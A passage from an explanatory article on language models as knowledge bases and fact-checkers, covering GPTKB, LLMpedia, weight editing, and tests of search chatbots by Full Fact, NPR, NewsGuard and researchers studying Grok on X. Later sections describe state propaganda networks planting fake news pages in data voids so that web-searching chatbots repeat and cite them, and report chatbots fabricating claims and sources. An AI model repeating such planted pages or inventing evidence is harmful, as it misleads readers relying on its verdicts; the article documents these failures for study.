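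Better models supply more accurate facts, though. In 2024 Hu and colleagues ran the same check on about 20,000 subjects from each of three models. Using web pages, they confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78% of GPT-4o's.

### An encyclopedia from memory

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write articles instead of triples, again without any search. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek V3 model wrote about 120,000 each. The links in each article supplied the subjects for later articles.

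The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 articles written by GPT-5-mini and found that Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. For each of those, a small model extracted up to ten claims from the article and compared them with the Wikipedia page. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and neither supported nor refuted the other 30.5%.

Wikipedia supported 94% of claims in the ten articles one link away from the starting point, Vannevar Bush, and 56% in articles six links away. The share of claims it refuted was never more than 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that evidence becomes scarce on obscure subjects, and that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about them.

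The figures don't establish this, because an unsettled claim may be a true detail that Wikipedia omits or a plausible invention. A companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), gives an example that supports the researchers' view. Wikipedia confirmed four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six unsettled, but a search of selected websites confirmed five of those six. Across the subjects missing from Wikipedia, however, the same kind of search left 42% of claims unsettled.

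The three models also wrote about different subjects. Only 7.3% of the subjects in their first 120,000 articles appeared in all three sets. This low overlap doesn't show that the models lacked each other's subjects, since GPT-5-mini went on to write nearly 900,000 more articles. On a sample of shared subjects, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. On samples from each model's own articles, the figures fell to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%.

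### Does the copy work as a knowledge base?

Copying a model's facts into a database gives each thing its own entry, but matching names to entries introduces errors. When Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases in which GPTKB 2.0 had treated two names as the same thing, 9 were wrong. The matching is still worth doing, because a version that identified things only by name listed 365 members of the Eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 listed 30 and the correct number is 21. Some of the extra members in GPTKB 2.0 come from confusing countries with their governments.

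A database can also count its contents, which a model can't do reliably. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many people it knew and got no useful number, while GPTKB v1.5 had entries for about 1.2 million. ChatGPT also said it knew of more men than women, although the database recorded 1.16 women for every man. They call ChatGPT's answer false, but the database gave a gender for only about 22% of people, so the ratio may just show whose gender the model tends to mention.

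No query can return facts that the model left out when asked. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It gave about 21 triples each time in 52 of the attempts, and about 38 each time in another 32. Relations that should hold in both directions often appeared in only one. Of 318,000 triples naming someone's spouse, only 8,000 had a matching triple in the other direction. Some of the matching triples may be missing because the spouse had no entry.

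The copy still doesn't give sources for its facts. GPTKB 2.0's website shows the chain of subjects that led to each fact and how the system matched the names. This explains how the fact entered the database but gives no reason to believe it. Hu and colleagues say adding references afterwards is possible but difficult at this scale, and they describe the database as an approximation of what the model treats as true.

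### Correcting one fact

An editor corrects Wikidata by changing a triple. The nearest equivalent in a language model is editing its weights, as Meng and colleagues did to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. If Australia moved its capital from Canberra to Perth, their method would update the model in three steps.

1. **Find the input.** Run text about Australia through the model and record the activations, $\mathbf{k}$, that enter the last weight matrix, $W$, of one MLP at the word "Australia".
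2. **Choose the output.** Search for an output, $\mathbf{v}$, that would make the model complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Perth".
3. **Change the matrix.** Adjust $W$ so that it turns $\mathbf{k}$ into $\mathbf{v}$, while changing its other outputs as little as possible.

In a simplified form, which leaves out a correction for the inputs that the matrix usually receives, the new matrix is

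$$W' = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}-W\mathbf{k})\,\mathbf{k}^\top}{\mathbf{k}^\top\mathbf{k}}$$

For any other input $\mathbf{x}$, the output changes in proportion to $\mathbf{k}^\top\mathbf{x}$, which measures how closely $\mathbf{x}$ resembles the activations for "Australia". A question that starts from "Canberra" produces different activations, so the edit may not affect it, and the model may still answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The edit may also disturb answers about Australia's currency or population, because those questions start from almost the same activations as the edited fact.

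Cohen and colleagues (2023) called the wider consequences of an edit "ripple effects" and built RippleEdits, a test with about 5,000 edits. The test uses six criteria, illustrated here mostly with the Australian example.

| Criterion | What should happen after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Perth is the capital of Australia, and Canberra no longer is |
| Compositionality I | The river through Australia's capital is now the Swan |
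| Compositionality II | The capital of the country where Cate Blanchett was born is now Perth |
| Subject aliasing | The capital of the Commonwealth of Australia is also Perth |
| Preservation | If a relation allows several answers, such as a country's official languages, adding one doesn't erase the others |
| Relation specificity | Australia's currency is still the Australian dollar |

According to the summary in *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), weight edits averaged less than 50% on these tests and failed most often on logical generalisation and compositionality. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, but the change lasts only while the fact stays in the prompt.

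*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeated the test in 2026 with 100 edits about well-known subjects. Preservation was perfect in every condition. Two conventional models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, scored only 41% to 65% on relation specificity, while models that fill in hidden words scored 51% to 73%. These ranges don't show which kind of model is better, because each score covers only the edits that worked, which numbered between 18 and 99.

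Later methods try to produce these ripple effects. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts that follow from it, and describes logical generalisation as the hardest of the six criteria. It also cites a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which proposed that facts with similar internal representations are more at risk of unwanted changes, as the formula above would suggest.

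### Outdated facts

Even a perfect editing method would need someone to notice that a fact had changed. Without edits, a model has no facts from after its training cut-off, the date of the newest text in its training data. In the first GPTKB, mentions of years dropped sharply after 2023, which matches GPT-4o-mini's cut-off.

A model's facts can be no newer than its cut-off, but many may be older. Training text accumulates over many years, and predicting it doesn't require a model to prefer the newest version of a fact. Suppose a town elected a new mayor two months before the cut-off. A few documents would name the new mayor, while hundreds might name the old one, so the model could easily answer with the old name. A model with a cut-off in 2026 could therefore be up to date on one town and five years behind on another. A Wikidata entry can include the years in which someone held office, but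 a model's weights contain no such dates for a user to check.

GPTKB 2.0 has the same problem, since it copied whatever GPT-5.1 had learned. To update it, someone would have to repeat the process with a newer model or find the outdated entries another way.

### What a model can add to a database

Databases have large gaps that models can help fill. In 2021 no major knowledge base recorded who had worked with whom, but GPT-3 correctly named three of Turing's colleagues. The first GPTKB contains 84,000 triples about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies. Hu and colleagues say Wikidata had no relations for either. In a sample of 1,000 subjects from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% had no Wikidata entry, and human checkers could confirm that about 90% of subjects without an entry existed.

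Wikidata is still far larger, with 113 million entries and 1.6 billion statements. Models also have gaps. Almost 44% of the nationalities recorded in GPTKB v1.5 belong to English-speaking countries, while about 1% are Chinese.

Hu and colleagues put the cost of extracting facts from a language model at about a hundredth of a cent per correct triple, compared with an earlier estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for databases that people build by hand. But their figure leaves out the cost of checking which triples are correct, which may be most of the expense.

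Razniewski and colleagues suggested using a model to check new entries instead of writing them. If someone tried to add that Leonardo da Vinci won the Turing Award, the model's low confidence would be a reason to reject the entry. However, GPT-3 also gave very low confidence to LeCun's American citizenship, so this check would have rejected a correct entry that was missing from Wikidata. A model that checks entries from memory is most likely to be wrong about obscure facts, which are also the facts most often missing from a database.

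### Checking entries against documents

A safer method is to have the model compare each statement with a document, which also serves as a source. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, tried this on Wikidata's entry for the Czech president Václav Havel, where 53 statements lacked a required reference. For one of these, about an award, their program searched the web and gave the results to Llama 3 70B a paragraph at a time. In about 15 seconds, the program found two pages that mentioned Havel's award.

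They measured accuracy on a biomedical dataset that already paired each statement with the summary of a research paper, so this test didn't involve searching. Half of the 3,438 statements were true. The researchers made the false ones by replacing one of the two things in a true statement, such as a gene or a disease, with another of the same type. The model could answer that the summary directly proved the statement, gave some indication of it or didn't support it, and only the first answer counted as approval.

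The model approved 764 of the 1,719 true statements and 107 of the 1,719 false ones. Its precision, the share of approved statements that were true, was 88%. Its recall, the share of true statements that it approved, was 44%. In most wrong approvals, the text supported only part of the statement. The model also missed relationships that were in the text, or failed to recognise a subject under a slightly different name.

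At these rates, the method seems better at finding sources than at finding errors. In a database of 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, it would approve about 422 true statements and 3 false ones. Only 47 of the 575 unapproved statements would be false, so a person looking for errors would still have to read more than 500 correct entries.

The model can also add facts that the document doesn't contain. In another demonstration, GPT-4 accepted a passage as proof that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence, although the passage didn't mention phosphorescence. GPT-4 supplied the information about phosphorescence from its training, so the reference it produced doesn't support the statement.

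### Letting the model look facts up

A model can also draw on an outside store of facts when it answers, and some models learn to do this during training. One example that Razniewski and colleagues mention is Google's REALM (2020), which treats the choice of passage as part of its prediction:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\sum_{\text{passages}} p(\text{passage}\mid\text{question})\;p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},\text{passage})$$

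Training makes the model more likely to retrieve passages that raise the probability of the right answer, so nobody has to label the useful passages. An editor can then correct a fact by changing the stored text, without changing the weights. This works only if the model follows the text when it contradicts what the model memorized in training, which T5 often failed to do in 2021.

In a more recent approach, the model writes a database query. The GPTKB 2.0 website uses a program called GRASP for this. When a user asks "What is Budapest known for?", GRASP finds the entry for Budapest and the relation "notable for", then writes and runs a query. The user can ask in any wording and can inspect the query to see which entries produced the answer.

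### Verdicts that are both true and false

A database that uses a model's verdicts must also handle contradictions. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Suppose "Valium is addictive" is both true and false. Then "Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese" is true, because its first part is true. But the first part is also false, so the moon must be made of cheese.

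Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a logic that blocks this step. They ask a model whether it can verify each statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The last column shows how often three leading models of 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) gave each combination of answers on 400 statements made from SimpleQA.

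| Can verify it? | Can refute it? | Meaning | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | False | 35.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Contradiction | 31.0% |
| No | No | Not known | 10.6% |

BeliefBank removed contradictions by reversing the model's less confident verdicts. Allen and colleagues' method keeps contradictions on record so a person can see which facts are in doubt.

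Across two datasets and six models, asking both questions raised accuracy (measured by macro F1) by about 6 points compared with asking once whether the statement was true. But the method gave a definite verdict on only about 54% of statements and took roughly twice the computation. Any method that skips hard statements would probably achieve some of this gain, and the researchers didn't compare theirs with discarding the model's least confident answers.

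They also tried the method on a small knowledge base about the safety of medicines. Their program started with 228 statements, used rules to derive 712 more and asked a model about them. It found 92 contradictions, including ones involving the derived statements that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The contradictions didn't spread, so the program could go on reasoning about other medicines.

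Allen and colleagues prove that using a model's verdicts doesn't break the rules of this logic, but their proof doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are correct. If the model confidently verifies a false statement about a medicine and can't refute it, the program will treat that statement as true and draw valid conclusions from it.

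## How do chatbots with web search perform as fact-checkers?

Web search lets a chatbot check a statement against web pages, including pages newer than its training data. This often works when reliable pages already address the statement. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six popular chatbots correctly rebutted false stories about three-quarters of the time. Chatbots are less reliable on claims that nobody has corrected yet, especially claims about pictures or videos.

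### Where a search-based check can fail

A chatbot with search has to find texts as well as judge a statement against them, and nobody has checked that those texts are reliable. In one 2026 case, a passenger nearly went out of a window on a Ryanair flight, and an AI-generated image of the window spread online. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about the image, and Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all wrongly described it as real. Full Fact reported the answers but not the searches behind them, so the cause of the errors can only be inferred.

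1. **The query.** The chatbot turns the question into search terms, such as "Ryanair", "passenger" and "window". These describe the incident, which really happened, and not the picture.
2. **The sources found.** The search returns news reports about the flight, perhaps along with posts that share the picture.
3. **The reading.** The reports support the statement that the incident happened. The chatbot has to notice that none of them supports the statement that the picture is genuine.
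4. **The missing source.** Until a fact-checker writes about the picture, there may be no page that calls it fake. The right answer is then that the chatbot can't confirm it, but "real" fits everything the search found.

Once Full Fact had published its article, all the models that had been wrong about the picture corrected themselves.

Other tests have found failures in how chatbots choose and use sources. Stanford HAI, a research institute, found that six commercial chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages. Nine of the ten websites they cited most were mainly in English. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. But it then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs,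 and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

Chatbots can misread even reliable sources. The German broadcaster DW describes a BBC test in which four chatbots answered questions about the news using BBC articles. Of their answers, 51% had significant problems and 19% contained factual errors that the chatbots had introduced. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), a larger study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, also concluded that chatbots routinely misrepresent news. More recently, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. NPR reports that most of those claims lacked a citation and only a small fraction were fabricated.

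### Full Fact's test of new claims

In February 2026, Full Fact's reporters began asking chatbots about claims they were checking. For each claim, they wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and gave it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, once just before publishing their own article and again afterwards. In five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some entries cover several models, so the number of wrong answers is higher than 39. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

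Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern pictures or videos. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. Chatbots also dismissed real footage as fake, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro said a video of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

Publishing a fact-check often helped, and several models cited Full Fact's article when they corrected themselves. But two Gemini models kept describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then falsely claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

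OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the pictures. A model that can't open a link can't examine the picture, but it could still report that instead of calling the picture real. Google said that Full Fact had tested outdated models, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the claims when the company retried them. However, Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then the chatbot could find Full Fact's corrections, so the retest shows little about how it would have answered on the first day.

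### Answers that change overnight

Full Fact's other project tests chatbots on ordinary civic questions about topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, researchers asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 questions on factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

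The results were better than in the test of new claims. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. Some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several gave rules that apply in only one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere. These answers left out a condition, an error that might not show up in a test that asks only for true or false.

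Full Fact also found that a chatbot could give a wrong answer one day and a right one the next. It found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, but someone who asks only once can't tell whether they got the right answer or the wrong one. With search, answers can vary because the pages returned can change, as well as the model's choice of words.

### A test with foreign propaganda

For the NPR test, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions and compared the answers with those of four search engines.

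In one story, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot pointed out that the question was based on a false claim.

The AI summaries at the top of search results rebutted the stories most of the time overall, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its poor result rests on at most 14 summaries. Microsoft said that its answers were based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources.

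NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary lists of links from search engines. In this comparison, a chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. This rule was generous to the search engines, because one accurate link among several false ones was enough to pass. The chatbots still failed less often, but with only 15 stories, a few unusual ones could have changed the results considerably.

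### Why the tests give such different pictures

Two more tests help explain the difference. In January, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). In May, the company Forum AI reported on a test of more than 3,100 questions about the news, including some about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

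| Test | Subject | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, new claims | Mostly pictures and videos | A major factual error | 39 errors, with no rate |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 15 propaganda stories | Anything short of a full rebuttal | About 25% of chatbot answers |
| NewsGuard, January | 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| Forum AI | Elections | A factual error, bias or poor choice of sources | 90% |

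NPR and NewsGuard reported about the same failure rates for chatbots, but NPR wrote in its headline that they did "surprisingly well", while NewsGuard warned that they tend to repeat falsehoods. The main difference is that NPR compared the chatbots with search engines, which did worse, and NewsGuard's audit had no such comparison.

The choice of claims probably explains much of the contrast with Full Fact's results. Full Fact asked about each claim before publishing its correction, while many of the propaganda stories had been online for weeks or months. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) for July 2025 similarly suggested that errors had fallen because there was less breaking news than in June, when events had outpaced the fact-checks that chatbots could find.

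Testing chatbots on older claims can overstate how well they check facts with web search, because a chatbot may find a published verdict that it couldn't have reached from the evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that used only claims already rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. PolitiFact was also the source the chatbots cited most.

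A study's results depend as much on how it scores answers as on which claims it tests. Forum AI's 90% figure includes answers that it marked down for bias or for their choice of sources. About 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, so at least 54 of those 90 percentage points come from answers with no factual error.

Partly correct answers also make scoring difficult. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such story, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Six paragraphs down, Meta AI warned that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a successful rebuttal because it required both an accurate opening and a correct conclusion. A scorer who gave credit for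 any accurate warning would have rated the same answer higher.

### Pages that mislead chatbots

The video about *Le Point* is part of a wider problem. When few reliable sites have covered a subject, a gap researchers call a data void, a false claim can dominate the search results. Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that Russia, China and Iran exploit these gaps and that chatbots then repeat the falsehoods.

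In an early test, NewsGuard checked whether chatbots would repeat false stories from a network of websites that imitated local newspapers (Sadeghi, 2024). John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who had fled to Moscow, created the network. One story claimed that a wiretap had been found at Donald Trump's home in Florida. *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (Axios, 2024) reports that the researchers gave 57 prompts to ten chatbots, which repeated the stories 32% of the time. The chatbots often cited the fake newspapers as reliable sources.

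In August 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots with web access answered every question about false claims in the news but were wrong 35% of the time. A year earlier, chatbots had often declined to answer. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the error rate doubled over that year, after companies made their chatbots answer more questions and connected them to the web. Both changes improved answers to some questions and worsened answers to others. With web access, a page can affect a chatbot's answers within hours of being published.

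One of the August questions tested the false claim that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated report that imitated a Romanian news outlet and used an AI-generated copy of his voice. TechBriefly (2025) reports that six chatbots repeated it as fact, and that several cited sites in Pravda, a Russian disinformation network. Perplexity cited social media posts as if they were credible, according to The Decoder. It had rebutted every false claim in NewsGuard's August 2024 test, but repeated almost half of those in the test a year later.

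These cases show that chatbots cite such pages, but not how often the pages cause a wrong verdict. In the NPR test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. Claude cited these sites more often in answers that failed than in answers that succeeded. The sites may have caused the errors, or there may have been fewer reliable pages to cite on the stories it got wrong.

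A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR. If so, planting false pages should work best on obscure subjects, where a few pages can make up most of the search results. Publishing a correction helps, but NewsGuard found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes gave equal weight to a hoax site and an authoritative fact-check.

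### Asking Grok on X

On the social network X, users can check a post by tagging Grok in a reply, usually with the question "is this true?", and Grok answers publicly. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok or a similar Perplexity account between February and September 2025.

The two assistants agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In most of the remaining cases, at least one presumably gave an intermediate answer.

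The researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so the benchmark for the chatbots is 64%, not 100%. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarises a later version of the study, with 188 posts, in which the gap was much smaller. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

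Versions of Grok tested through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the Grok account on X did. OpenAI and Google complained that API testing misrepresented their chatbots, but it seems to have made Grok look better than it was on X.

Wack and Warren studied a random tenth of the requests that contained phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. To check that Grok wasn't just approving or rejecting everything, they had Perplexity's search model judge a sample of the same posts. Excluding claims it couldn't resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than the 52.6% found by Renault and colleagues, probably in large part because they exclude mixed verdicts. The two systems can also agree because they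 retrieved the same misleading page.

Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. A reader of an answer without a named source or link can't tell whether Grok found a reliable page, misread one or relied on its training.

Few of the posts that users asked Grok about received any other public check. Only 3.3% carried a visible Community Note, a correction written by X users and rated by other users. X never displays notes that confirm a post is accurate, although contributors wrote 2,981 of them for these posts. Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm claims. True or mostly true verdicts made up only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those on Snopes, another fact-checking site. A chatbot that checks a true but surprising claim is therefore less likely to find a page that settles it.

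*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined a sample of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that Grok's answers usually reach few people besides the person who asked. It also found that Grok usually answered before a helpful Community Note appeared, and concluded that Grok complements Community Notes. Other evidence suggests that Grok may partly replace them. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a study by Zhou and Hou which found that the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below their earlier trends in the three months after Grok's launch. If people write fewer corrections because they can ask a chatbot, chatbots will have fewer corrections to draw on when they search the web.

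### What AI verdicts do to readers

A verdict can mislead a reader even if the checker is usually right. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) tested this with ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search. They recruited 2,159 people in the US and used 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline before saying whether they believed it, and a control group saw only the headlines.

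*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%), but called 4 of the 20 true ones false (20%) and was unsure about 13 (65%).

| | ChatGPT was right | ChatGPT was wrong or unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false headlines | 18 | 2 |
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 17 (4 called false, 13 unsure) |

Seeing these assessments didn't improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. It made them less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and more likely to believe false headlines that it was unsure about. Nearly all the headlines it was unsure about in this test were true.

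Newer systems make fewer such mistakes, but people still follow the remaining ones. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 US adults in total. In the first, participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated that headline again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 with live web search and began every answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". One version drew on left-leaning news sites and the other on right-leaning ones. In the second experiment, participants chose which version to use.

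Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. But wrong and inconclusive answers also changed people's trust significantly. Participants had to consult the chatbot and rated the headlines again immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show how many people would choose to consult one or how long the effect lasts.

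Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by chatbots changed the beliefs of 1,592 Americans about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI made people less likely to believe false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.
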